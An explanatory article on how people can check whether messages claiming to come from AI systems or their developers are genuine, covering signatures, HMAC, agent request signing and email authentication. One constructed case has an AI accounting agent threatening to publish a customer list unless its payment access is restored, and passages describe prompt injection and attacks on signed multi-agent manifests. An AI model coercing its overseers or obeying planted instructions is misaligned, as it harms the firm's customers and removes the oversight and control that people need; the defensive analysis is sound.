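# How People Can Verify Messages That Claim to Come from an AI System or Its Developers

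## What it means for a message from an AI system to be genuine

Message verification means finding out whether a message comes from the sender it names and whether its reader can rely on it. Banks and armies have long had procedures for this, and computer scientists later developed precise terms for how machines recognise one another across a network. AI systems and their developers are newer kinds of sender. A customer might get an email about an unexpected charge in the name of OpenAI or Anthropic, two American AI companies. An office worker might get a note from a program that handles the firm's orders and writes its own emails. Someone on a forum might claim to be an AI that has escaped from its makers. Some such messages are forgeries. Others come from the sender they name but are still false, and a real AI system can also make a real threat.

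"Genuine" is too broad a word for sorting these messages because it covers several properties that a message can have or lack independently. It helps to identify the parties before distinguishing these properties.

### The parties

An AI model is the trained program that produces the text, and the developer is the company that makes and runs it. An operator is the person or organisation that sets a model up for some purpose and gives it standing instructions, such as an airline that puts a chatbot on its website. An agent is a model that can act through tools like email, a browser or code, and can send messages by itself. A user is someone who talks to the system the operator has set up. The reviewer is whoever receives a message and has to decide what to do about it, whether a user, an employee or a person with no connection to the system. The claimed sender is the party named in the message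 as its source.

The companies use these words differently. *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, uses "operators" for the companies and individuals that access Claude through its programming interface. OpenAI's corresponding document, the *Model Spec* (2025), calls the same kind of customer a "developer". (OpenAI revised the document in August 2026, but its *Model Release Notes* mention no change to these roles.) A notice from OpenAI "to developers" is therefore meant for customers who build on its models, not for rival AI companies. The roles also depend on a participant's position in the conversation, not on who or what the participant is. An Anthropic employee who writes standing instructions for Claude is an operator, and a Claude model that assigns tasks to other copies of itself can be one too.

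A human in the loop is a person who must approve a system's action before it takes effect. On the sender's side, this person reads an agent's draft and presses "send". On the receiver's side, a reviewer decides whether to approve the payment or password change that the message requests. Often there is no such person on the sender's side, so the reviewer may well be the first person to read the message. Anthropic notes that operators frequently do not watch conversations as they happen, and that some run automated pipelines with no human user. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of identity systems for agents, describes agents that carry out transactions and start other agents across company boundaries, mostly without continuous human supervision.

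A deceptive message gets its reader to act by making them believe something false. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007), a reference work for writers of internet standards, similarly defines deception as an event that may lead an authorised party to receive false data and believe it. A coercive message tries to get compliance by threatening harm, and everything in it may be true. A bluff is both deceptive and coercive. The difference matters because exposing the falsehood in a deceptive message removes the reason to comply, whereas a threat that the sender can carry out still gives the reader a reason to comply after the reviewer has confirmed every detail.

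### Five questions

A message passes the origin test if the claimed sender both produced and sent it. Both conditions matter because a company's machine may send words that a stranger produced. If an employee writes a notice about tonight's maintenance and signs it with the name of the company's AI assistant, the notice fails this test because the assistant didn't produce it. It passes the other tests, since she is authorized to announce the maintenance and the notice is new, unaltered and correct.

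A message has integrity if it has not changed since its sender sent it. Shirey limits the term to whether the data have changed, excluding whether what they represent is accurate or their source is trustworthy. If a mailing-list program cuts the last paragraph off a developer's notice, and everything left is true, current and within the developer's rights to say, the notice fails only on integrity. In practice, integrity and origin are hard to check separately. Shirey points out that nobody can confirm the source of altered data. A digital signature (a number computed from the message with a secret key) lets recipients check both.

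A message has authority if its sender has the right to say or ask what it contains. That right can cover some subjects and not others. If only the press office may announce releases, a support agent that truthfully tells a customer that a new model comes out on Tuesday fails on authority and nothing else. Agents have no legal personhood, so their authority always comes from the person or organisation they act for. Otsuka and colleagues hold that each time one agent passes a task to another, the set of permitted actions must narrow. They also find no deployed standard for checking a chain of several hand-overs, so a reviewer may have no technical way to confirm that a message sent through one was authorised.

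A message is fresh if the sender made it for this occasion. Data with a confirmed source may, in Shirey's words, "have originated at any time in the past". Suppose intruders copy a developer's customer records on 3 March, and the developer notifies customers that month. If a stranger resends the notice in June, a customer may believe there has been a second theft, even though the developer wrote the notice and the theft it describes did happen.

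A message is true if its statements are correct, apart from the statement of who is writing, which is a matter of origin. For a request, truth depends on the reasons given, and for a threat, on whether the sender can and would carry it out. If a developer's security team writes in good faith that no customer data leaked, then learns the next week that some did, its message was false but met every other criterion. Shirey excludes truth from authentication and tells writers of standards not to use "authenticate" for proving a fact.

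The questions build on one another, and Burrows, Abadi and Needham, in *A Logic of Authentication*, a paper of 1990, worked out how. They wanted to state exactly what two computers are entitled to believe after an exchange of messages. With P for the receiver, Q for the sender and X for a statement, three of their rules lead from a message to belief in its content (the wording here is simplified):

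```
P believes the key is Q's,  P sees X encrypted with Q's secret key  →  P believes Q said X
P believes X is fresh,      P believes Q said X                     →  P believes Q believes X
P believes Q controls X,    P believes Q believes X                 →  P believes X
```

"Said" means only that Q sent the statement at some time, perhaps years ago. If the statement is also fresh, P can conclude that Q still believes it. "Controls" means that Q has authority over the subject, as when everyone trusts a certain server to issue good keys, and this allows P to believe X too. The logic assumes integrity, meaning that nobody can alter an encrypted passage or piece one together from fragments. It leaves out unencrypted text because anyone can forge it.

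The logic assumes that parties believe what they say, and Burrows and colleagues state that they do not try to deal with an untrustworthy sender. This assumption is reasonable for two servers exchanging keys, but it is a poor one for a language model, which can produce a fluent statement that nobody had grounds for. It is also unsafe for a company, which can be mistaken or lie. The inference from authority to truth is therefore the one step that a human reviewer cannot copy from the machines, so the reviewer needs to check separately whether the message is true.

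### Four constructed cases

Suppose a person opens an account in the name of a well-known model and posts: "My developer retires me on 30 June. Write to the company and protest." The date is correct, but the developer has published it, so anyone could have looked it up and it isn't evidence that the post came from the model. The message fails on origin because the model didn't write it, and on authority because nobody gave this person the right to speak for the model or the company. People do write posts that readers mistake for an AI's, and including a correct detail is an easy way to make one convincing.

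Next, suppose a user asks a developer's own chat assistant how long the company keeps conversations. The assistant answers that the company announced last week that it deletes them after a day, but the company made no such announcement. The assistant did write this answer and nobody has altered it, but the answer is false. It also lacks authority, because the developer set the assistant up to answer questions, not to issue statements in the company's name. If the developer had given it that right, the answer's only fault would be that it is false. A reviewer could use the log to prove that the assistant wrote the answer, but not to check whether the company made the announcement.

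In another case, a stranger fills in the sign-up form on a developer's website with someone else's email address. In the name field, he types that the recipient's card has been charged $499 and gives a telephone number to call. The developer's mail server then sends its usual welcome email, with those words after "Hello". The server and the sender's address are real, but the stranger wrote the payment notice, and there was no charge. The message fails on origin, authority and truth, and passes only on integrity, because the email arrived exactly as it left the server.

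In a final example, an AI agent that keeps a firm's accounts writes to the manager: "Restore my access to the payment system by noon or I publish the customer list." The agent has the list and the means to publish it, and would do so if its access were not restored. The message lacks only authority, because no one gave the agent the right to make demands.

| Message | Origin | Integrity | Authority | Freshness | Truth |
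|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person posing as an AI | fails | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| Real AI inventing a statement by its developer | passes | passes | fails | passes | fails |
| Stranger's text from the developer's real mail server | fails | passes | fails | passes | fails |
| Real agent making a real threat | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |

All four messages in the table have integrity and freshness, so a reviewer who checked only those would accept them all. All four lack authority, which makes it a good thing to check early. Checking authority is not enough by itself, because the security team had full authority when it sent its mistaken notice. It does, however, distinguish the agent's email from an ordinary final demand. A developer that writes "pay by Friday or we suspend your account" also threatens a loss, but its contract allows it to.

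These verdicts describe facts that a reviewer can judge only from signs. Microsoft Research's *Rethinking trust in direct messages in the AI era* warns against reading too much into one sign. The padlock symbol that browsers displayed for encrypted connections confused users and led them to underestimate risk. The Microsoft researchers propose a tag that ties a message to the sender's account in a reputation system, so that someone is accountable for the message whether or not an AI drafted it. In their examples, recipients consider other evidence as well as the tag. A bank customer who sees a valid tag and a high reputation still checks where the link leads. Another person gets a call from someone with a valid tag and a middling reputation who claims to be a distant relative, and hangs up and reports him because he asks for private details about the family.

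### What "the AI sent it" can mean

Even if the manager has established beyond doubt that the firm's accounting agent wrote the email, that doesn't establish why the agent wrote it.

The model may have acted on its own initiative. The fault then lies in the model or its set-up, and both the operator and the developer need to know, since other copies may do the same. Or the operator may have ordered the message, in which case the agent is its author about as much as a typist is the author of a dictated letter. A third possibility is that someone planted a command in a web page or email, which the agent read while working and mistook for a legitimate instruction. Engineers call this prompt injection, and OpenAI lists malicious instructions hidden in a website among the ways its models can come to pursue the wrong objective.

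OpenAI and Anthropic both try to train their models to resist such steering. OpenAI gives quoted text and tool outputs no authority by default. Anthropic wants Claude to treat instructions in a shared email as information, not commands, and to be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic. Both companies admit that their models do not always behave as intended, so a reviewer cannot rule out steering just because the developer forbids it. It is also sensible for people not to treat a message as authoritative merely because it claims to be.

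All three explanations can produce the same message, so the evidence has to come from records of what the operator instructed and what the agent read. Those records can be incomplete or misleading. OpenAI states that its customers can give a model "assistant" messages that the model never generated, so a transcript that attributes a line to the AI does not prove that the AI wrote it. OpenAI may also insert instructions that neither the customer nor the user knows about, and it withholds the reasoning of some models, though it may provide a summary. Running the agent again does not settle which explanation is correct, because the same model can respond differently to the same input.

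"The AI" is also a loose term. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the model, meaning the trained artefact, from the agent, which is one configured deployment with its instructions and tools, the workload, which is a single running process, and delegated identity, which is the right to act for some person or organisation. Thousands of processes can run one agent, and unrelated agents can share one model, so "Claude wrote this" does little to identify the source of a message. Certificates for running processes exist, but they prove only that a trusted process is communicating, not what it will do next. Many firms do not use even these. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right, 45.6% run them on shared keys, and the remainder let them use credentials inherited from people. Where an agent uses an employee's credentials,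 its messages may go out under that employee's name.

### Two kinds of error

The false acceptance rate is the share of false messages that a reviewer accepts as genuine, and the false rejection rate is the share of genuine messages that the reviewer rejects as false. A reviewer can bring the first rate to zero by rejecting every message, or the second to zero by accepting every message, so reporting only one rate is not enough to show that a verification procedure works.

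Suppose an office receives 1,000 genuine notices and 10 forged ones in a year. Its procedure rejects nine of the forgeries and 5% of the genuine notices, which makes one false acceptance and 50 false rejections. Only nine of the 59 rejected messages, or 15%, were forgeries. Nobody acted on the 50 genuine notices, one of which may have concerned a stolen password. The claim "We catch 90% of forgeries" would be accurate but would leave out those false rejections.

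How sure a recipient should be that a message is genuine before acting on it depends on the action requested. Let *p* be the probability that the message is genuine, *A* the harm from a false acceptance and *R* the harm from a false rejection. Acting on the message is better when *pR* > (1 − *p*)*A*, or equivalently when *p* > *A* / (*A* + *R*). If paying a forged invoice does 99 times as much harm as delaying a real one, the reviewer should be more than 99% sure before paying. The threshold is often lower for requests to stop something. Anthropic wants Claude to comply with genuine requests from the company to pause, even if Claude disagrees, because it considers stopping rarely harmful and the ability to stop a model an important safety mechanism. If stopping wrongly does a ninth as much harm as continuing wrongly, the threshold is 10%. An attacker who knows this can send false stop orders,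 so the estimate of *A* has to include the harm from repeated interruptions.

Both errors apply to a particular question about a message, such as its origin or its authority, rather than to the message as a whole. A manager who discards the accounting agent's email as a hoax, because no AI should make such demands, is right that the agent has no authority to make them. But he has made a false rejection about origin, since the agent did send the email. It also still has the customer list.

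## Digital signatures and what a valid one proves

A valid digital signature proves that someone with a particular secret key signed exactly these bytes at some time. It does not show who signed them, when they did so, whether they had the right to send the message, or whether its contents are true, and each of these needs separate evidence.

### Signing and checking

The sender's software first makes two linked keys. The sender keeps the private key secret and gives out the public key. In principle, anyone could work out the private key from the public one, but with keys of normal size this would take existing computers far longer than anyone could wait.

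To sign a message, the software first runs it through a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a number of fixed size, called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits whether the input is one word or a whole book. Changing a comma produces an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. The software then applies the private key to the hash to produce the signature. The recipient's software hashes the message that arrived, applies the public key to the signature and compares the two results. If they match, the signature is valid.

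RSA, a scheme from the 1970s that remains in wide use, can show this with small numbers. A sender multiplies the primes 53 and 61 to get *n* = 3233. The public key is *n* together with the exponent 17, and the private exponent is 2753. The sender picked 2753 because 17 × 2753 = 46,801, which is one more than a multiple of 52 × 60 = 3120. Number theory then guarantees that raising any number below 3233 to the power 2753, and the result to the power 17, leads back to the starting number, provided that one keeps only the remainder after dividing by 3233 (written "mod 3233"). To keep the example short, let the message be the number 65, with no hashing:

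```
signing:             65^2753 mod 3233 = 588
checking:            588^17  mod 3233 = 65    message reads 65: valid
checking a forgery:  588^17  mod 3233 = 65    message reads 66: invalid
```

The recipient needs only 17 and 3233 to do this. A forger who changes the message to 66 has to find a new signature whose 17th power leaves a remainder of 66 when divided by 3233. This is easy with such a small key. He can try all 3,233 candidates, or he can divide 3233 by one prime after another until he reaches 53, the sixteenth prime, and then calculate the private exponent as the sender did. Real RSA keys usually have 2,048 bits or more, which makes *n* a number of over 600 digits. No publicly known method can factor such a number on existing computers, and trying every candidate is even less realistic.

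Hashing shortens the message and also prevents a type of forgery. Without it, a forger can pick the signature 2, calculate 2^17 mod 3233 = 1752, and have a valid signature on the "message" 1752 without the private key, though he can't choose what that message says. When the sender signs hashes, the forger would also need to find a text whose hash is 1752, which is impractical with a 256-bit hash.

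Because the check covers exact bytes, harmless changes make it fail too. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, tested this on image files that served as receipts for an AI agent's actions. A separate Ed25519 signature, from a newer scheme with much shorter keys than RSA, was valid for the untouched file but failed after every other kind of handling, including compression, resizing, cropping and a screenshot. A square barcode containing an authentication code passed in 94% of trials on average, because a barcode reader can find and repair a damaged barcode. It failed in 8% of trials even when nobody had altered the image. Someone who receives a screenshot of a signed message therefore has no signature to check, and a failed check does not by itself show that anyone forged the message.

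### Codes made with a shared key

Many systems use a method called HMAC, which takes less computation than a digital signature. The sender and the recipient hold the same secret key. The sender's software hashes the message together with the key and attaches the result, and the recipient's software repeats the calculation. If anyone without the key has changed the message, the two results differ.

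HMAC cannot settle a dispute between the two parties who share the key. Suppose a firm shares an HMAC key with an AI developer and shows a judge a message in which the developer promises a refund. The code on the message is correct, but the firm could have computed it, so it doesn't prove to the judge that the developer sent the message. If the developer had signed the promise with its private key, the firm could not have made the signature, and the developer would have to argue that somebody stole or misused the key.

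Kodathala's own system, aiAuthZ, published in July 2026, has this limit. It is a gateway, a program on a separate machine that decides whether an AI agent may carry out each action it attempts. Each user shares an HMAC key with the gateway, so the gateway could compute a valid code for any user. The people who run the gateway can therefore rely on its log to show which user gave an order, but an outsider who distrusts them cannot. Kodathala accepted this limit for speed and simpler key management, and recommends private-key signatures where outsiders need to check who gave an order.

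### Old messages sent again

A signature does not become invalid just because the message is old. If the developer had signed its March notice about the data theft, the stranger's copy in June would still carry a valid signature. A date in the signed text helps if the recipient checks it. When machines exchange messages, the software can reject old ones.

In aiAuthZ, the HMAC code on each user's message covers the user identifier, the session identifier, a hash of the text, the time, and a nonce, which is a random number that the user's software uses only once. The gateway first rejects any message whose time falls outside a 300-second window. It then recomputes the code, and finally checks the nonce against a list of those it has already seen and rejects repeats.

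Suppose an eavesdropper copies the order "pay invoice 212" at 10:00. If he resends it at 10:02, the gateway rejects it because the nonce is already on its list, and if he waits until 10:20, the gateway rejects it as too old. He cannot change the time or nonce, because the code covers both and he lacks the key to recompute it. The window also keeps the list short, since the gateway can delete a nonce once any message carrying it would be too old to pass. A firm that runs several copies of the gateway must give them a shared list, or one copy could accept an order that another has already processed.

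The gateway also requires each of the agent's actions to carry the identifier of the latest message that passed the checks, and it then applies the rules for the user who sent that message. Text claiming the owner's approval gives the agent no further rights. To test how much the identity check contributes, Kodathala rebuilt nine incidents from an earlier study of misbehaving agents. Rules about the actions alone, such as which files an agent may open, stopped four of them. Adding the sender's identity stopped all nine, including five in which an attacker posed as the owner. Kodathala also wrote the simplified alternative used in this comparison, so the results show what the identity check adds to this design but do not rank competing products.

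In a set of banking tasks, checking the user's identity did not help prevent prompt injection. The real user had sent a genuine, fresh message, and the agent then followed the attacker's text under that user's name. Rules about the actions, mainly a list of known payees, blocked all seven harmful steps the agents attempted, but also blocked one legitimate first payment to a new payee.

### Whose key it is

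All of this assumes that the recipient knows whose public key it is. Anyone can pick two primes, publish their product as a public key under the name "Anthropic Security" and sign messages that pass every check against that key. In the logic of Burrows, Abadi and Needham, the recipient's belief that a key belongs to a particular sender is a premise, and it has to come from outside the exchange.

On the web, the public key usually comes from a certificate, a short document that links the key to a name and is signed by a company called a certificate authority. The authority's own public key came with the recipient's browser or operating system, so the recipient relies on whoever chose which authorities to include. For most websites, the authority checks only that the applicant controls the domain name. A fraudster who registers a name that resembles a developer's can therefore get a valid certificate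 for it.

A thief who copies a private key can make signatures that nobody can tell from the owner's. The owner then has to revoke the key by publishing a notice that it should no longer be trusted, but this helps only recipients whose software checks for such notices. The thief can also backdate messages, so the date on a message doesn't show that it was signed before the theft. A record the thief doesn't control, such as the recipient's own log of when the message arrived, can help show this.

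Two people can also check each other's public keys without an authority by comparing fingerprints, which are short numbers derived from the keys. Messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Signal show one for each conversation, and if both people see the same digits, nobody has substituted a different key. They have to compare the digits in person or over another channel they already trust, ideally before an important message arrives.

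Most people don't find this step unless someone tells them about it. In *Is that you, Alice?*, Vaziripour, Wu and colleagues (2017) studied 36 pairs of participants using WhatsApp, Viber and Facebook Messenger. In the first phase, the researchers warned participants about threats to their conversations but did not explain the comparison, and on average 14% found and completed it. In the second phase, they also explained why the comparison matters, and the rate rose to 79%, though it took 11 minutes on average. The rate would probably be lower among busy people at work, since these participants were in a laboratory and had just heard the explanation.

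Better software solves part of this problem. For *Action Needed!* (2018), the same research group changed Signal to prompt users to compare keys and to simplify the steps, then tested both versions with 30 pairs of untrained users. People found and completed the comparison faster in the new version, but many still weren't sure what it was for, and someone who doesn't know that may ignore a mismatch. An office that relies on fingerprints would do better to compare them in advance, with someone at hand who can explain them, than to leave the comparison to an employee who has just received a suspicious message.

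### What AI systems sign today

Mail servers sign much of the world's email, and some image generators attach signed records to their files. Signatures also come from AI systems, on the requests that agents send to websites and on the reasoning that Claude produces before it answers.

HTTP Message Signatures, an internet standard from February 2024, describes how to sign a request to a web server. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) applies it to bots and agents under the name Web Bot Auth. That text was still a working-group draft in September 2026, but companies already use the method. According to OpenAI's help page for website owners, *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, the browser that ChatGPT operates on OpenAI's machines signs its requests. The *ChatGPT Agent* entry in the AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted at MIT, records the same practice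 for OpenAI's earlier agent.

Each request includes the address https://chatgpt.com to identify its signer. The website's software fetches OpenAI's public keys from a fixed place at that address and checks the signature against them. Any website owner can run this check because the keys are available to anyone. Owners rarely have to set it up themselves, since Akamai, Cloudflare, HUMAN and Vercel, which filter or host traffic for many websites, do it automatically.

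The software has to record which address each key came from. Meunier and Major describe an attack that is possible if it stores only the keys. An attacker first visits under his own address, and the website's software stores his key. He then signs a request with that key but gives someone else's address as the signer's. The software finds the key in its store, confirms that the signature is valid and attributes the request to the other party, who cannot notice.

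A valid signature of this kind covers only parts of a request. The programmer Simon Willison found one on a request from ChatGPT in August 2025. It covered the website's name, the page's path, the request type and the signer's address, with a nonce and a lifetime of one hour. It did not cover the body of the request, which holds the text a browser submits through a form. An agent can add a hash of the body and sign that too, but Meunier and Major do not require it, because most automated traffic only fetches pages. Some agents sign only the website's name. Anyone who observes such a request can attach its signature to a different request to the same website until the signature expires, and their draft recommends a lifetime of at most 24 hours.

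Suppose ChatGPT fills in the enquiry form on a museum's website. The museum's server can confirm that the request came from a holder of OpenAI's key. If the signature is like the one Willison found, it does not protect the words of the enquiry, so a machine that handles the request inside the museum's network could change them without invalidating the signature. The signature also does not show which user asked ChatGPT to write, or whether that user had any right to. The employee who reads the enquiry learns the result of the signature check only if the museum's software passes it on.

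Mistakes in the checking software can also cause it to reject valid signatures. SeatGeek, a ticket seller that built its own checker for ChatGPT's requests, lists several mistakes its engineers had to avoid, such as assuming that the signed parts always come in the same order. Meunier and Major add that failing to fetch the keys is not evidence that the signer is malicious, and that a missing signature is no evidence about the sender at all.

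Web Bot Auth has no way to revoke a stolen key. The owner can remove the key from the published list, but each website keeps accepting it until its stored copy of the list expires, which takes a day in the draft's example. Meunier and Major also forbid HMAC codes. An agent that visits the whole web would need to share a secret with every website in advance, and nobody could later prove which side had made a given code.

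Claude's reasoning carries a different kind of signature. When a customer's program turns on extended thinking, Claude writes its reasoning in "thinking blocks" before the answer. According to Anthropic's programming guide *Extended thinking*, each block has a signature field that verifies Claude generated it. Anthropic's servers check this field when the program sends the block back, which it must do when Claude uses tools partway through its reasoning. A program therefore shouldn't be able to pass off edited reasoning as Claude's own.

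Someone who only reads the reasoning cannot make this check. AWS's *Thinking encryption*, which documents Claude on Amazon's cloud service, explains that the signature field contains the full reasoning in encrypted form. Anthropic states that the readable version returned by Claude 4 models is a summary. In *The text in Claude Code's “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna reports finding a 600-character signature with no text beside it in the session logs of Anthropic's coding tool, and writes that only Anthropic holds the key. As with an HMAC code, an outsider can check the signature only by asking the company that made it. The signature also belongs to the reasoning and not to the answer, so a reader who sees a screenshot of Claude's "private thoughts" and its reply cannot verify either.

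### Valid signatures on wrong instructions

Agents also send messages to one another, and a person may see only the result of the last one. Google's A2A protocol lets companies sign the card that describes an agent, but it leaves decisions about identity and permission to other protocols, as Otsuka and colleagues note. A2A also has no field for protecting the messages themselves. In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured what signing such messages would add.

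In the set-up, one agent lists the requirements in a user's request. Two others each propose values for some of the settings, and a final agent combines the proposals into a decision, such as a payment schedule or a grant of access. The 48 tasks are invented, and each has three settings and two mandatory requirements, so a program can score every decision exactly. A run counts as unsafe if the system carries out a decision that breaks a requirement.

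The researchers passed on the requirements in several ways. The simplest in the table below is a structured list that nothing checks. In a manifest, each requirement pairs an exact quotation from the user's request with a rule that code can test, for instance that two settings may add up to no more than 7. Code tests the final decision against every rule, allows one correction, and blocks the decision if a rule is still broken. The signed manifest adds a signature, which code checks on arrival. The table gives the share of unsafe runs for Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

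| How the requirements travelled | No attack | Altered on the way | False revision shown to one agent | False line added before signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured list, no check | 56.2% | 91.7% | 64.6% | 79.2% |
| Unsigned manifest, decision checked | 14.6% | 79.2% | 14.6% | 41.7% |
| Signed manifest, decision checked | 14.6% | 0% | 14.6% | 37.5% |

When someone altered unsigned requirements in transit, the code tested the decision against the forged rule, and 79.2% of runs were unsafe. When the requirements were signed, the code detected the change and the system almost always refused to act. Chen and colleagues point out that the design guarantees this result, so it confirms that the software works but is not a new finding. Even with signing, none of the altered runs ended in a correct decision. The pattern was the same with two other small models, where unsafe runs fell from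 50.0% to zero (gpt-oss-20b) and from 91.7% to zero (gemma-4-12b).

The drop from 56.2% to 14.6% without an attack came from checking the decision, and the signature added nothing. Most of the drop came from refusals, since correct decisions rose only from 43.8% to 47.9% with the unsigned manifest and did not rise at all with the signed one. Only Qwen3-8B improved, and it made many mistakes to begin with. The other two models seldom broke a requirement, and the manifests made them slightly worse (unsafe runs rose from 2.8% to 11.1% for one and from 8.3% to 16.7% for the other), because the code enforced requirements that the first agent had miscopied. The paper's headline figure, a fall in unsafe runs from 69.4% to 9.0% under attack, combines the effects of signing and checking.

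Ordinary code did this checking better than a language model given the same information. Of 61 decisions that broke a requirement, the code flagged 78.7% and the language model 59.0%. The code missed the rest because the manifest was wrong. When the researchers supplied a manifest with the correct requirements, no run was unsafe under any attack that came after signing.

For the last column of the table, Chen and colleagues added one false line to the request before the first agent read it, such as a line withdrawing a requirement. The agent copied the false version into the manifest, and the software signed it. With signed manifests, unsafe runs rose from 14.6% to 37.5% for Qwen3-8B, from 11.1% to 63.9% for gpt-oss-20b and from 16.7% to 97.2% for gemma-4-12b. In every one of these unsafe runs, the manifest was already wrong when it was signed. The original runs used an HMAC code, and later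 re-signing the stored manifests with Ed25519 did not change the result of any of the 832 checks. The tasks were small and artificial, and the researchers did not test any leading model, so the percentages may not carry over to the systems that companies use. The cause of the failure still applies to those systems, because a manifest signed after an error will pass verification with the error in it.

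Chen and colleagues therefore propose checks between writing the manifest and signing it. The most effective one looks for words such as "must" and "only" in the user's request and refuses to sign if the manifest leaves out a sentence that contains them. On the recorded runs, the checks blocked every unsafe decision that the added line had caused. They also refused 45.8% of ordinary requests with Qwen3-8B, 11.1% with gpt-oss-20b and 22.2% with gemma-4-12b. Of the 22 ordinary requests refused with Qwen3-8B, seven would have ended in an unsafe decision, eleven would have produced no result anyway and four would have gone well. The researchers took some of the word lists from the wording of their own attacks, so an attacker who phrases the line differently might get past the checks. For actions that can't be undone, the researchers also recommend that a person read and confirm the requirements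 before the software signs, but they have not tested how well people do this.

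## Messages that claim to come from an AI company

A message in an AI company's name may arrive as an email, a social media post or text in the company's own chat window. Email has the most developed checks. Before delivering an email, the receiving server usually runs three, called SPF, DKIM and DMARC. All three concern the domain, the part of an address after the @ sign. They don't show who at that domain wrote the email or whether it is true.

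### What a mail server checks

An email has two sender addresses and a display name. The envelope sender is the address where servers return mail they can't deliver, and readers rarely see it. The visible sender is the address in the "From" line. The display name, such as "Anthropic Support", appears next to the visible address, and the sender can set it to anything. Many phone apps show only the display name until the reader taps it. Email originally had no way to check any of the three, so anyone could write in any company's name.

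SPF (Sender Policy Framework) checks the envelope sender. The owner of a domain uses DNS, the public directory in which computers look up domain names, to publish a list of the machines that may send its mail. The receiving server looks up the list for the envelope sender's domain and checks whether the machine delivering the email is on it. A forger can pass this check by using his own domain for the envelope sender and the company's domain for the visible sender. Genuine mail can fail it after forwarding, because the forwarding machine isn't on the company's list.

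DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) adds a digital signature to an email. The sender's mail server signs the body and some of the header lines, usually including the visible sender and the subject, and names the domain it is signing for. The receiving server fetches that domain's public key from DNS and checks the signature. The signing domain does not have to match the visible sender's. The mail server holds the private key, so a letter from the chief executive and an automatic receipt can carry the same kind of signature. The signature also doesn't cover the delivery address, so anyone who receives a signed email can resend it unchanged to thousands of strangers, and the signature remains valid until any expiry date the sender set.

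DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) connects these results to the sender address that the reader sees. An email passes DMARC if it passes SPF or DKIM for a domain that matches the one in that address. Under the usual setting, a subdomain such as mail.openai.com counts as a match for openai.com. The domain's owner also publishes a policy that asks receiving servers to refuse emails that fail, treat them as suspicious or take no special action. Owners who choose the last option get reports about forgeries, but the forgeries may still reach inboxes.

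In the constructed cases below, lab.example belongs to an AI developer, and post.example and lab-help.example belong to a forger.

| Email | SPF | DKIM | DMARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's notice, sent directly | passes | passes | passes |
| The same notice, forwarded automatically from an old account | fails | passes | passes |
| The same notice, sent on by a mailing list that adds a footer | passes for the list's domain | fails | fails |
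| Forgery with lab.example as the visible sender | passes for post.example | passes for post.example | fails |
| Forgery with lab-help.example as the visible sender | passes | passes | passes |
| Stranger's text inside the developer's automatic invitation | passes | passes | passes |

DMARC stops the forgery that uses the developer's exact domain if the developer has asked servers to refuse messages that fail its checks and the receiving server does so. It also wrongly rejects the notice with the added footer. The forgery from lab-help.example passes every check because the forger owns that domain and can publish any lists and keys for it.

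Recipients can look up an email's SPF, DKIM and DMARC results themselves. Gmail, for instance, displays them under "Show original". But a pass only helps someone who knows whether the domain belongs to the company.

### Which addresses belong to the company

OpenAI has a help page listing five domains that its customers may receive email from: openai.com, mail.openai.com, sales.openai.com, tm.openai.com and c-openai.com. It uses tm.openai.com to send invitations to workspaces (shared accounts for teams) and GPTs (customised versions of ChatGPT). The page also lists the company's official social media accounts and telephone number. OpenAI promises never to discuss a customer's account details over social media, and asks people not to engage with any social media account that offers to help with their OpenAI account.

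Only the owner of openai.com can create mail.openai.com, because a dot separates "mail" from "openai.com". OpenAI also owns c-openai.com, but the hyphen makes that a separate domain, which anyone could have registered first. In ITPro's *Hackers are capitalizing on AI hype to ramp up social engineering attacks*, John Bruggeman, a security executive at the technology company CBTS, recommends "blocking obvious lookalike domains". Because c-openai.com looks like the addresses people learn to distrust, an employee who applied that advice by eye would probably block it and lose genuine mail. A looser rule that accepts every address ending in "openai.com" would let that mail through, but it would also accept any domain that a stranger registers by putting a few letters and a hyphen in front of the name. Comparing the whole domain with OpenAI's list avoids both errors, as long as the list is up to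 date.

Anthropic (2026) states on a similar page, dated 16 March, that all its marketing emails come from addresses ending in anthropic.com or claude.com, and lists eight of them. The domain has to come directly after the @ sign or a dot, because an address at my-anthropic.com also ends in anthropic.com but could belong to a stranger. The page covers only marketing emails, so it doesn't help a customer who receives a receipt, a login code or a warning about their account. Replying to a listed address doesn't help either, because nobody reads mail sent there.

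Neither page gives a public key or signature that readers could use to check a statement by the company. Readers have to rely on the page itself, so they should reach it by typing the company's web address, because a link in the doubtful email could lead to a copy with the forger's domain added to the list.

### Forgeries with the wrong domain

Microsoft's *AI brands as bait* (2026) describes a campaign that ran from 20 to 22 April and reached people at more than 2,000 organisations, mostly in the United States (62%), the United Kingdom (18%) and India (9%). The emails had the display name "Anthropic Teams" or "Anthropic PBC" and the subject "Claude Appeal Request" with a date. The senders claimed that the recipient had broken the "Account Usage Policy", that Anthropic had opened an appeal, and that Claude's features would be limited until a review. Anthropic calls its rules the "Usage Policy",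 but few customers would know that, and a forger can easily correct the mistake.

An attached PDF contained instructions to copy an appeal number and click a link. The link opened a page at dash.awaydouble.org where recipients had to prove they were human, a step Microsoft thinks was there to keep out automatic scanners. A second page, at servicing.pureplantcravings.com, displayed Claude's logo, repeated the accusation and gave a one-time access code. The last page was offline when Microsoft investigated, but Microsoft concluded from the domains and code shared with other attacks that it had probably shown a Microsoft login. In this kind of attack, the criminals' page passes the victim's login to the real service and keeps the token the service returns, which lets the criminals into the account.

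Neither awaydouble.org nor pureplantcravings.com belongs to Anthropic, so a recipient who looked at the browser's address bar before logging in could have recognised the forgery. It is less clear whether the mail checks could have caught it earlier, because Microsoft does not give the address the emails came from or their SPF, DKIM and DMARC results. If the criminals used their own domain to send the emails, the messages could have passed all three checks, since none of the checks covers the display name.

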